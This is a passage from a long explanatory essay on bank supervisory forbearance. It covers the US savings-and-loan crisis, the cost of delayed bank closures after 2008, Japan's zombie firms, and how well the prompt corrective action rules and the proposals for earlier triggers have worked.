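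Kocherlakota and Shim then ask how soon the supervisor should act if collateral can collapse in any of several periods. When a collapse is very likely, the supervisor should stop projects as soon as it happens. When it is less likely, but still too likely for full insurance, the supervisor can leave projects alone after an early collapse and stop them only if the collapse comes in the final period, when stopping them no longer sacrifices growth. Two banking systems in the same condition today may therefore need different treatment if the collapse was more expected in one than in the other.

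Kocherlakota and Shim apply their analysis to Japan, where land prices fell in the early 1990s. The authorities guaranteed deposits and avoided closing weak banks, and critics condemned both policies. Kocherlakota and Shim argue that both may have been right, given how the risk looked beforehand. But they do not estimate how likely the fall had seemed, so they have not shown that the policies were right. Their argument also conflicts with Eto's view that delay made the crisis worse.

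The model leaves out gambling. Its entrepreneurs cannot switch to riskier projects, and its bankers make no decisions, so waiting never gives anyone the chance to make the bet in the first example. In 2004, Shim studied a different case, in which bankers choose how much effort to make and can hide their results. Under the best policy in that case, the supervisor always acts promptly, but may close only part of the bank or use a lottery to decide between closure and rescue.

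Whether to wait depends on why the bank is insolvent. The case for forbearance is good if an unlikely shock has hit sound borrowers and the supervisor can stop the bank from taking new risks, but poor if the bank lent badly and can continue to do so. Supervisors often cannot tell which is true, and those who want to delay for career reasons can always blame an unlikely shock.

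## What has delayed intervention in banking cost?

In the early 1980s, US authorities left hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations (thrifts) open. Closing them at the start of 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. Some of the additional losses would have occurred even without the delay. Later studies have tried to separate these from the losses caused by waiting, and they suggest that waiting is expensive, though less so than the two totals imply.

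### The savings-and-loan crisis

Thrifts made home loans at fixed interest rates for decades and funded them with deposits whose cost could rise at any time. When interest rates soared around 1980, a thrift might earn 8 per cent on its mortgages and pay depositors 11 per cent, losing $3 a year on every $100 it had lent. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, later reported in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* that thrifts lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their capital, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets, fell from 5.3 per cent of assets in 1980 to 0.5 per cent in 1982. By then 415 of the 3,287 thrifts, holding about a third of the industry's assets, were insolvent.

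The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured thrifts' deposits, had reserves of $6.3 billion, about a quarter of what it needed to close the insolvent thrifts. Many officials also believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates returned to normal. The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, therefore lowered the capital requirement from 5 per cent of insured deposits to 4 per cent in November 1980 and 3 per cent in January 1982.

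Two older rules weakened the requirement further. A thrift calculated it on its average deposits over five years, so a fast-growing thrift needed less capital relative to its current deposits. If deposits rose from $100 million to $500 million in equal yearly steps, the average was $300 million and the required capital was $9 million, or 1.8 per cent of current deposits. Thrifts less than 20 years old could hold even less. A new thrift with $2 million of capital could have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

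The Bank Board also relaxed its accounting rules. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and list the remainder as an asset. The rule on goodwill went further. Suppose a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one that held a $100,000 mortgage and owed depositors $100,000. At the interest rates of the time, the mortgage was worth only $80,000, so the buyer recorded the $20,000 shortfall as goodwill, which counted towards its capital.

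From July 1982 the buyer could write off that goodwill over 40 years, at $500 a year. Since the borrower still had to repay the full $100,000, the buyer could also record the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Together the two entries added $1,500 a year to reported profits for about a decade, although nobody had put any money into the failed thrift. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67 per cent of the industry's capital under the Bank Board's rules.

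Interest rates did fall, and the industry made a profit every year from 1983 to 1986. But the number of insolvent thrifts kept rising, to 705 at the end of 1985. Deregulation had given thrifts new powers to lend and invest beyond home mortgages, and the weak capital rules let them increase their total assets by 56 per cent in three years. An insolvent thrift's owners had the same reason to gamble as the owners of the insolvent bank in the previous section, and the Bank Board could do little to stop them. Until 1987 its examiners had no authority to classify loans by the likelihood of repayment or to make thrifts set money aside promptly for losses. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984.

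The FDIC's figures show that the authorities closed few insolvent thrifts and that the later failures were expensive. The last column is the estimated cost of each year's failures divided by the failed thrifts' assets.

| Year | Insolvent thrifts at year-end | Failures during the year | Cost per $100 of failed thrifts' assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 415 | 73 | $7 |
| 1983 | 515 | 51 | $3 |
| 1984 | 695 | 26 | $16 |
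| 1985 | 705 | 54 | $33 |
| 1986 | 672 | 65 | $52 |
| 1987 | 672 | 59 | $38 |
| 1988 | 508 | 190 | $48 |

The count of failures excludes mergers that the Bank Board arranged at no cost to the insurer. The Board arranged 184 such mergers in 1982 but only 14 in 1984, so excluding them does not explain that year's low count.

By the end of 1988, the FSLIC's liabilities exceeded its assets by $75 billion. Congress passed a law in 1989 to replace it, which the administration estimated would cost at least $166 billion, according to *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990). That was about 20 per cent of the deposits the FSLIC had insured. The US General Accounting Office later calculated a total cost of $160.1 billion, including money from private sources. According to Econlib, an online library of economics, taxpayers had paid $124 billion by the end of 2004, and healthy thrifts and banks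 had paid about $30 billion more. Published estimates varied for years, from less than $100 billion to $500 billion, according to Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*.

### Why the totals overstate the cost of waiting

The $25 billion and $160 billion figures measure different things. A national commission calculated the $25 billion figure in 1993 by assuming that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 per cent. If the true shortfall was 20 per cent, closing them in 1983 would have cost about twice as much. Consumer prices also rose by about half between 1983 and 1995. The $160 billion figure includes the cost of thrifts that were still solvent in 1983 and failed later, some after oil and property prices collapsed in Texas. Stricter capital rules might have prevented some of those failures, but closing the thrifts that were already insolvent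 would not have been enough.

A more general difficulty is that supervisors do not choose at random which banks to leave open. A bank with sound loans and good branches soon finds a buyer, while one with many bad property loans may stay open because nobody wants it. Suppose a supervisor closes the first bank at once, costing the insurer 5 per cent of the bank's assets, and closes the second two years later, costing 30 per cent. If hidden losses meant that closing the second bank on the first day would already have cost 22 per cent, the delay added 8 percentage points, rather than the 25 suggested by comparing the two banks.

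This selection problem affects the table above. Many thrifts that failed in 1982 held sound mortgages with interest rates that were too low, while later failures involved more loans that borrowers would never repay. The rise from $7 to $52 per $100 of assets therefore reflects both delay and a change in the kind of thrift that failed. But if supervisors spare the banks most likely to recover, a simple comparison understates the cost of waiting.

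*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* tries to avoid the problem by comparing US states rather than individual thrifts. Some states had much more forbearance than others in the 1980s, but a state's economic troubles might have caused the forbearance instead of resulting from it. The study therefore uses only the differences in forbearance predicted by how widely one type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s, since bad loans in the 1980s could not have affected that spread. The method works as long as those charters did not affect the states' later economies except through forbearance, which nobody can fully verify.

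At first, states with more forbearance had more lending and property activity, but after the policy ended in 1989 they had larger falls in property, credit and output growth. The study estimates that stricter policy could have prevented the US recession of 1990–91. That claim goes much further than the state comparison, because differences between states do not directly show what would have happened if the whole country had changed its policy. For example, some of the property investment that a strict state lost may have gone to a lenient one. The timing still matters for judging forbearance, because the policy would have looked successful for several years.

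### Bank failures after 2008

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, asked how much the FDIC could have saved by closing banks earlier. They studied 433 commercial banks that failed between 2007 and 2014, and used each bank's own accounts to set an alternative closure date.

Reported capital was a poor guide to that date because banks can be slow to admit that loans have gone bad. Cole and White therefore used measures that reduce capital to account for loans on which borrowers have stopped paying. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and reports capital of 5, but 8 of its loans are in default and it has set aside nothing for them. A measure that treats half of those loans as lost would reduce its capital to 1. The alternative closure date is when adjusted capital falls below 2 per cent of assets. On average, the banks reached it 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them.

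The FDIC estimated that the closures cost it $49.8 billion. Cole and White found that delay could have accounted for up to $18.5 billion (37 per cent) of this. They conclude that supervisors should make banks recognise bad loans sooner, either by demanding earlier write-downs or by adopting a capital ratio like theirs.

Comparing each bank with itself at an earlier date avoids the selection bias of comparing bad banks with good ones, but hidden losses remain a problem. If a half-built housing estate was already worthless on the earlier date but still on the books at full value, the loan behind it would have cost the FDIC the same on either date. An estimate that attributes all later losses to delay would wrongly count that loss as money that earlier intervention could have saved. This is a good reason to treat $18.5 billion as an upper limit, as the wording "as high as" implies.

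The estimate also assumes that regulators could have closed the banks on the earlier dates and sold them on reasonable terms, but there were few buyers early in the crisis. The sample contains only banks that failed. Other banks may have fallen below the same threshold and recovered, and a regulator who followed the rule would have closed those too. A full estimate would subtract the cost of these unnecessary closures from the savings.

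### Do supervisors see failures coming?

A supervisor can act early only if it recognises which banks are in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 US bank examinations from 2000 to 2023. The records cover roughly 10,000 banks, of which about 550 failed.

After an examination, supervisors rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on the CAMELS scale, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Of the ratings given to banks in the year before they failed, 70 per cent were 5 and only 7 per cent were 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank was unusual in having a rating of 2 before it collapsed in March 2023.

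Given one bank that fails within a year and one that does not, the ratings rank the failing bank as riskier about 96 per cent of the time, partly because supervisors both set the ratings and close the banks. In slides from February 2026, Correia and colleagues report that the figure drops to about 66 per cent for failures four to five years ahead (a coin toss would score 50). A combination of accounting measures, including how fast a bank's lending has grown, scores 78 per cent. Supervisors are good at recognising a bank that is already in trouble, but much worse at spotting the rapid growth that often comes before the trouble.

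About 30 per cent of banks rated 5, the worst rating, and 6 per cent of those rated 4 failed within the next three years. A supervisor who closed every bank rated 5 would therefore close many that could have stayed open for at least three more years.

Supervisors respond to what they find. On average they start a new examination about 415 days after the last, but in the year before a bank fails the interval falls to 177 days. They also make weak banks correct their accounts. In the five years before failure, a bank's ratio of capital to assets typically fell by about 9 percentage points, and about 4 of those points came from revisions to accounts it had already submitted. Federal authorities took public enforcement action against more than 80 per cent of the banks that failed, compared with about 35 per cent of those that survived.

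Supervisors usually choose the closing date as well. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 closed on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. The July 2026 revision of *Supervising Failing Banks* emphasises that supervisors base closures on hard information about capital, but that their own examinations partly produce this information. A supervisor who does not press a bank about its bad loans may therefore never see a capital ratio low enough to justify closing it.

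The boundary between forbearance and failure to see a risk is less clear than it first appears. In the 1980s, US bank supervisors reduced their own ability to detect risks. According to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, the number of federal and state examiners fell by 14 per cent between 1979 and 1984, as agencies froze hiring and relied more on computer analysis of banks' reports. The average interval between examinations grew from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986, while the number of banks rated 4 or 5 rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985. The agencies also sent experienced examiners from the north-east to help in other regions, shortly before a crisis in New England. By the end of 1986, 1,814 commercial banks under FDIC supervision had gone three years without an examination.

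### What stricter supervision changed

Supervisors are strictest with banks in trouble, so comparing strictly supervised banks with others would normally be subject to the selection problem. Correia and colleagues found a group of banks for which the strictness of supervision depended largely on the calendar.

Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many smaller US banks, and earlier research had found that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do. If a state examiner had led a bank's last inspection before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a federal examiner was likely to lead the next one, and vice versa. Before the crisis, banks due for a federal examiner had almost the same ratings, capital and shares of bad loans as banks due for a state examiner. The first inspection after the collapse had lasting effects, because examiners were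 so busy during the crisis that they concentrated on banks they had already identified as weak.

The main comparison covers about 3,600 state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and good ratings before the crisis. Correia and colleagues estimate that at least one federal-led inspection in the 18 months after Lehman's collapse had the following effects:

| Outcome up to the end of 2013 | Effect of stricter supervision | Average in the sample |
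|---|---|---|
| Banks that failed | 3.2 percentage points more | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to failure | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| FDIC's cost as a share of a failed bank's assets | 9.2 percentage points lower | 22% |
| Growth in lending since mid-2008 | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

Strictly supervised banks also recognised more losses and paid smaller dividends. Over the crisis, the reduction in dividends equalled 1.4 per cent of their pre-crisis assets, which left the banks with more money to absorb losses. Strict supervision had about twice as large an effect on failures among banks in areas where house prices fell sharply as among other banks.

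The increase in failures suggests that some banks under lenient supervision were weak enough that a federal examiner would have closed them. The evidence on cost is less certain because it comes from only 116 failed banks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on cost runs from a reduction of about 19 percentage points to a very slight increase.

The cost estimate is also subject to selection bias. The inspection schedule makes the two groups comparable before the crisis, but the estimate includes only banks that failed, and strict supervisors probably close some healthier ones. Suppose a lenient supervisor closes three banks with assets of 100 each, and each costs the insurer 22. A strict supervisor closes the same three at the same cost, plus three healthier ones that cost 8 each. The average cost falls from 22 to 15, but the total rises from 66 to 90. Strictness has cost the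 insurer 24 if the three healthier banks would have recovered, but has saved it 42 if they would have failed later at a cost of 22 each.

Correia and colleagues acknowledge that closing healthier banks probably explains part of the lower cost, along with smaller dividends, faster closure and more accurate accounts. They estimate that faster closure explains about a third of the reduction, or 3.2 percentage points, which is about 15 per cent of the average cost of a failure. Cole and White's figure of 37 per cent was for a similar delay of 12 to 18 months, so most of the apparent cost of waiting may come from other differences in how supervisors treated the banks.

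The 15 per cent figure is rough because it requires the strong assumption that the timing of closure was unrelated to a bank's losses. Correia and colleagues regard it as an upper limit because banks with larger losses tend to fail sooner. But if the worst banks fail early, early closures look more expensive than they otherwise would, so the comparison understates the savings from speed rather than overstating them.

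Closing banks sooner can also mean selling them when few buyers have money, the problem Acharya and Yorulmazer described. Failed banks attracted, on average, a third to half as many bidders in 2009–11 as in 2012–14.

The reduction in lending is the clearest cost of strictness. Some of it may have been desirable, because weak banks sometimes lend to failing borrowers only to avoid admitting a loss. But lending to businesses fell too, and those loans had lower default rates during the crisis. The banks also closed branches and cut staff. In a November 2026 summary on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Correia and colleagues present this as a trade-off between cheaper failures and the supply of credit. The figures come from smaller banks, so we can learn little from them about the cost of waiting to close a very large one.

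### Japan's zombie firms

A deposit insurer's costs don't include the harm that weak banks do to other businesses. The best-known evidence comes from Japan. After share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, many Japanese banks had too little capital to write off their bad loans. They lent insolvent borrowers more money or charged them less interest to keep the old loans from officially going into default. Economists call such borrowers zombie firms. Supervisors tolerated the practice for years.

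Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, looked for zombie firms among listed companies from 1981 to 2002. Banks do not label loans as favours, so the researchers calculated the least interest that a very safe borrower would have paid on each firm's debts. A firm that paid even less was probably getting help from its bank. For example, if the safest borrowers paid 3 per cent, a firm with debts of 100 should have paid at least 3 a year. If it paid 1.5, the researchers counted it as a zombie.

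By this measure, zombies made up between 5 and 15 per cent of firms until 1993 and more than 25 per cent in every year after 1994. They kept workers and customers who might otherwise have gone to healthier competitors. Industries with more zombies created fewer jobs and had lower productivity, and the healthy firms in them invested less and hired fewer people.

These industries might have been in decline, which would have produced both more zombies and less investment. The researchers therefore compared healthy firms with zombies in the same industry. A fall in demand should hurt both, but if zombies harm their competitors, healthy firms should lose some of their usual lead in investment and hiring as the number of zombies rises. The researchers found this pattern, though a downturn that was especially hard on healthy firms could also produce it. The study also measures banks' leniency towards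 borrowers, so it does not show how much of the damage stricter supervisors could have prevented.

Some evidence on that link comes from other countries. Correia and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found on-site inspections made Portuguese banks less inclined to refinance zombie firms. In Italy, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as bad after an unexpected inspection.

The Japanese findings also weaken the argument for forbearance that Kocherlakota and Shim applied to Japan. In their model, continuing one project does not take workers or customers from others. If a weak bank left open supports firms that hold back better competitors, the economy loses more each year, and none of that loss appears in the deposit insurer's accounts.

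## Did prompt corrective action end the delays?

After the savings-and-loan crisis, Congress gave supervisors less freedom to wait. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 requires them to take set measures as a bank's capital falls and to close the bank within about three months once the capital is nearly gone. Supervisors have mostly obeyed this rule, known as prompt corrective action, and they no longer leave banks open for years after the accounts show that the capital has gone. But the accounts tend to show this late, and the failures of 2006–10 still cost the deposit insurer about a quarter of the failed banks' assets.

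### The five categories

The rule sorts banks into five categories by their capital ratios. Regulators have used the limits below since 2015, when they raised some of the original figures and added the common equity ratio.

| Category | Common equity | Tier 1 capital | Total capital | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | 8% or more | 10% or more | 5% or more |
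| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% or more | 6% or more | 8% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | Below 6% | Below 8% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 4% | Below 6% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three ratios divide capital by assets weighted for risk. Their definitions of capital range from common equity, which is roughly the shareholders' own money, to total capital, which includes some long-term debt. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by unweighted assets. A bank must meet all four limits to stay in one of the top two categories. Tangible equity excludes goodwill, which made the thrifts' accounts look stronger than they were in the 1980s.

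The FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) sets out what follows in each category:

- A well-capitalised bank faces no special restrictions.
- An adequately capitalised bank needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from many savers and which let a bank grow quickly.
- An undercapitalised bank must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. It needs approval to open branches, buy other firms or start new activities. Its supervisor may also impose measures from the next category.
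- A significantly undercapitalised bank must also limit its senior officers' pay. The supervisor has to order it to raise capital or merge, cap the interest it pays on deposits and restrict its dealings with affiliates, unless these steps would not serve the rule's purpose. Other options include dismissing directors and managers.
- A critically undercapitalised bank goes to a receiver, who winds it up, or a conservator, who runs it, within 90 days.

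The bank's supervisor and the FDIC can depart from the 90-day rule if they agree that another course would better limit the insurer's long-term losses and record why. After 270 days, they must appoint a receiver or conservator unless they certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail.

The main restrictions on undercapitalised banks apply without an order from the supervisor. A supervisor can also move a bank down one category for unsafe practices, though not into the lowest one. Between January 2006 and March 2010, only the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used this power, and it did so twice.

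The 1991 Act also requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, unless the government decides that doing so would put the wider financial system at risk.

### How a bank moves down the ladder

In 1992 Gilbert, in *The Effects of Legislating Prompt Corrective Action on the Bank Insurance Fund*, described an invented bank with assets of 94. It has 5 in cash, 40 in securities and 49 in loans, after setting aside a reserve of 2 for loans that may go bad. It owes depositors 89, so its equity is 5. When borrowers default, the first 2 of losses use up the reserve and the rest reduce equity. Today's limits for leverage and tangible equity would place the bank as follows:

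| Loans written off | Equity | Equity as a share of assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.3% | Well capitalised |
| 3 | 4 | 4.3% | Adequately capitalised |
| 4 | 3 | 3.3% | Undercapitalised |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.7% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.7% | Critically undercapitalised |
| 7 | 0 | 0% | No equity left |

When write-offs reach 4, the owners lose their dividends and have 45 days to submit a plan. At 4.5 they must find new investors or a buyer, and at 5.5 the 90-day period begins. Once the bank falls below the 4 per cent limit, further losses of about 1.9, less than 4 per cent of its original loans, take it to the lowest category. A bank that writes off its bad loans all at once could pass through all the lower categories in a single quarter, before anybody has carried out a plan.

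Suppose the FDIC closes the bank when its equity reaches zero. On paper, its remaining assets exactly cover its deposits of 89. But the securities, which the bank still records at 40, would sell for only 35, and the loans, recorded at 44, would sell for 33. Including the bank's cash, the FDIC can raise 73.

The FDIC could pay the insured depositors their 70 and sell all the bank's assets for 73. It would share the proceeds with the uninsured depositors, who are owed 19, in proportion to their claims, so it would recover 57.4 and lose 12.6. Or another bank could take over all the deposits, along with the cash and securities. The FDIC would keep the loans and pay that bank 49 to cover the gap, for a loss of 16 minus whatever the buyer paid for the business. The least-cost rule would favour the second method only if the buyer paid more than about 3.4.

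The securities were already worth only 35 at the start, when the bank reported a ratio of 5.3 per cent. At market prices it had no equity, yet the ladder would have classed it as well capitalised.

### Would the rule have saved money in the 1980s?

Before the rule took effect, Gilbert, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, asked whether it was likely to reduce the insurer's losses. The rule's supporters argued that weak banks gamble. If so, banks that had been weak for longer should have cost the insurer more when they failed.

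Gilbert tested this on 854 commercial banks that failed between 1985 and 1990. Banks whose equity had been below 5 per cent of assets for at least five quarters cost the insurer an average of 27.4 per cent of their assets. Those that had been below that level for no more than one quarter cost 26.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The first group had also shrunk by about 15 per cent in the year before failure, which raised its losses as a share of remaining assets. Measured against assets a year before failure, losses were 22.0 per cent for the first group and 25.2 per cent for the second.

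A bank's capital ratio a year before failure did not predict the FDIC's loss either, after Gilbert controlled for bad loans, region, size and how the FDIC handled the failure. Gilbert attributes this to supervisors having already restrained weak commercial banks. Only 6 per cent of the banks that had been weak for a long time paid a dividend in their final year, compared with 45 per cent of those that had been weak briefly or not at all.

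This result does not show that delay was harmless, because supervisors may have closed the worst banks soonest. It also may not apply to thrifts, whose supervisors were less effective. An earlier study that Gilbert cites found that thrifts cost more to resolve the longer they had been insolvent.

The FDIC later found that if the rule had been in force from 1980 to 1992, it would have closed 343 banks earlier, or about a fifth of all the banks that failed. These banks had stayed open for an average of 174 days beyond the 270-day limit. Closing them on time would have saved about $825 million, or 8 per cent of the cost of those failures and 2 per cent of the cost of all bank failures in the period. Six large banks accounted for some 60 per cent of the savings.

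The estimate is low partly because it excludes most of the loan losses that appeared during the extra months. The FDIC assumed that many of those loans were already bad on the earlier date, so it counted only the cost of running the banks, such as branch expenses and the high interest they paid for funds. Cole and White's much higher estimate for the failures after 2007 started from an earlier date, when capital adjusted for bad loans had run low.

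In *Comment on Examination and Enforcement*, Gilbert considers even $825 million too high. Finding a buyer for a failing bank takes time, and supervisors in the 1980s could barely keep up with the closures they had. With less time, the FDIC would have had to pay off depositors and sell assets piecemeal at more banks, which usually costs more.

The FDIC also counted 143 problem banks, with $11 billion in assets, that survived even though their tangible equity had been low enough for long enough to require closure under the rule. Many of them raised new capital within a year of the date when they would have had to close. The rule might have led them to do so sooner, in which case few would have had to close.

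Some closures were late simply because of the OCC's own definition of insolvency. Until December 1989, it could close a national bank only after the bank had used up both its equity and its loan-loss reserves. In the six states with the most failures, the OCC closed 38 per cent of failed national banks later than the 1991 rule would have allowed, while state authorities closed 17 per cent of theirs late. The OCC had fixed much of this problem before Congress acted, although most of the decade's failures had already happened by then.

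### The failures after 2007

The rule was under little strain in its first fifteen years, and no insured bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The financial crisis was its first serious test. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked the banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

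| What had happened by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or dissolved at little or no cost to the insurer | 46 |
| Open and no longer in either group | 30 |
| Total | 569 |

All 270 failures cost the insurer money, with a median loss of 27.7 per cent of assets. Another 25 banks failed without reporting capital ratios low enough to put them in the three lowest categories, and their median loss was 29.1 per cent. After GAO controlled for the banks' financial condition, prompt corrective action was associated with losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

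Supervisors did what the rule required for banks in the lowest capital category. The inspectors general found that they closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalised banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, using the permitted extension. Judging by reported equity, supervisors had also stopped waiting until a bank's capital was gone. The median failed bank reported equity of 1.76 per cent of its assets in the quarter before failure, compared with minus 1.03 per cent between 1980 and 1994.

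The insurer lost 25 per cent of failed institutions' assets in 2006–10, up from 21 per cent in 1980–94. For commercial banks alone, the loss rose from 11 to 25 per cent. The FDIC warned in 2011 that these were early estimates and that the true losses would not be known for five to ten years. The losses show that positive equity on paper offered the insurer little protection. But because the later crisis was unusually severe, the comparison cannot show that prompt corrective action made losses worse.

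A slightly higher trigger would have made little difference, because the banks' assets were worth much less than they reported. When independent advisers valued the assets of 190 failed banks for immediate sale, the median discount was 36 per cent. Suppose a bank reports assets of 100 and equity of 2. If the assets would fetch only 64, closing the bank leaves a shortfall of 34. Acting when equity was 4 would still have left a shortfall of 32 if the loans were already bad. Prices in a forced sale during a crisis exaggerate the damage, and the FDIC often arranged to share future losses with a buyer instead, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

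Banks also fell through the capital categories too suddenly for gradual measures to work. The inspectors general examined 108 banks that failed after entering the process. Only 22 had passed through all three of the lowest categories, and 20 had dropped straight from one of the top two into the lowest. The typical bank failed two quarters after it became undercapitalised, which left little time to write a restoration plan, let alone raise money from investors who feared losing all of it.

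### Why the triggers fire late

Capital is one of the last things to fall when a bank gets into trouble. A bank might first lend too much to property developers, then find that some cannot pay, and then set money aside for losses. Its capital shrinks only when those losses exceed its profits. Nearly all of the 45 national banks that failed between January 2008 and July 2010 had capital well above the top category's limits a year before failing.

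Other measures gave earlier warning. GAO's model combined capital with earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities, reliance on unstable funding and concentration in a few kinds of lending. Using data from early 2008, it estimated the average chance of failure within a year at about 20 per cent for the banks that later failed without triggering the rule, and about 3 per cent for healthy banks.

The second reason is that banks report their own losses and can be slow to admit them. In *How prompt was regulatory corrective action during the financial crisis?*, Loveland (2016) used an option-pricing method and valuations from the sales of failed banks to estimate how bad their loans had been. Banks that failed in 2008–10 had consistently under-reported the damage. Some reported adequate capital while insolvent at market value. The more impaired a bank's loans were, the smaller its reserves tended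 to be relative to them.

After correcting capital for these hidden losses, Loveland found signs of forbearance up to 18 months before seizure. This can be true even though the inspectors found that supervisors nearly always met the 90-day limit, because the 90 days start only when *reported* capital falls low enough. A supervisor can close a bank on time even if the bank was insolvent for more than a year before that date.

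Whether those months count as forbearance depends on what the supervisors knew. Some losses may have become clear only when buyers made their bids. But GAO looked at 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 per cent had been on a supervisor's watch list in their last two years, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Supervisors therefore knew that most of these banks were in difficulty, though not necessarily that they were insolvent.

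Loveland's result also differs from what Gilbert saw in the 1980s, when failing banks' reserves kept pace with their overdue loans until they failed. The 1991 rule may explain the difference by giving banks a stronger motive to hide losses, since crossing a limit now brought automatic penalties. Neither study tests this, and they measure bad loans differently.

The third reason is that supervisors' own examinations partly determine the capital ratio, as Correia and colleagues emphasise. Between 2008 and November 2010, half of the FDIC-supervised banks with the worst rating had to make material corrections to their accounts, and examiners prompted most corrections of this kind. Supervisors therefore kept some discretion over how the ratio was measured, even though the rule removed their discretion over how to respond to it.

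Supervisors could use their ordinary powers before capital fell, but they often used them late. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received their first enforcement action, formal or informal, in the 180 days before they failed. For later failures, the share dropped to about 22 per cent. Examiners told the inspectors general that a bank's apparent strength limited what they could do about its risks. Stephen Steinbrink, a former senior OCC official, gives an example from Texas in the 1980s. An examiner who warned a bank's board about property lending might find that half the directors were property developers who would not believe the warning.

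### Proposals for earlier triggers

GAO had foreseen much of this. In 1991 it proposed a series of "tripwires", the first of which would have forced supervisors to act on unsafe practices while a bank's capital was still intact. Congress adopted part of the idea in section 39, a companion to the capital ladder. Section 39 required regulators to set standards for management, pay, asset quality and earnings, with numerical limits for the last two, and to act against banks that missed those standards.

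Congress withdrew the requirement for numerical limits in 1994, after complaints about the burden on banks. Regulators then issued the standards as guidelines, which left them free to decide when to act, although the early triggers were meant to replace that discretion. From January 2006 to March 2010, the OCC used section 39 to demand plans from 21 banks, and the other regulators hardly used it. They preferred their older enforcement powers, which they considered quicker and equally effective.

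GAO renewed the proposal in 2011. It surveyed 29 specialists from regulators, research and industry, and 23 wanted to modify the rule. The three most popular changes were adjusting the capital limits for each bank's risks, raising the limits for all banks, and adding a trigger based on something other than capital. Of the 28 who answered a question about an asset-quality trigger, 26 thought it would help.

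An earlier trigger will also catch more banks that would have survived, so it needs a milder response than a late one. In GAO's model, a large rise in bad loans (one standard deviation) increases a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 per cent. That is a useful warning, but about 92 of every 100 such banks would still be open a year later. Closing them all would be absurd, but limiting their growth or dividends might be reasonable, because a healthy bank can recover from a year of slower growth.

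The FDIC objected that triggers other than capital carried a greater risk of unintended consequences. Its caution had some basis, since regulators had tried in the 1990s to build loan concentration into the capital rules and failed to find a reliable measure. GAO replied that the FDIC had not explained why the risk would be greater.

A less radical repair would keep the capital ratio but deduct likely losses from capital before calculating it. In 1992 Gilbert tried a version that subtracts from equity any amount by which one-third of a bank's nonperforming loans exceeds its reserve. Nonperforming loans are those at least 90 days overdue or on which the bank has stopped recording interest. His version also subtracts any amount by which the bank's securities have fallen below their recorded value. A bank with equity of 5, nonperforming loans of 9 and a reserve of 1 would see its equity fall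 by 2, to 3, before any adjustment for securities.

With this measure, the number of failed banks that had spent at least five quarters below 5 per cent rose from 374 to 546, so a trigger based on it would have caught many of them sooner. But Gilbert still found no link between the time a bank spent below 5 per cent and the insurer's loss. Cole and White later proposed a similar ratio, based on more favourable evidence. Either ratio would miss loans that a bank keeps out of default by lending the borrower more, as Japanese banks did in the 1990s.

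Only the proposal for higher limits has become law in any general form, through the changes of 2015, which left the 2 per cent limit for closure unchanged. Regulators considered triggers other than capital after 2011 but had not adopted them by April 2023, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). Silicon Valley Bank had reported strong capital the year before it failed. In 2024 GAO suggested to Congress triggers such as exposure to interest rates, concentrated lending and poor management. Congress had not acted by February 2026, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

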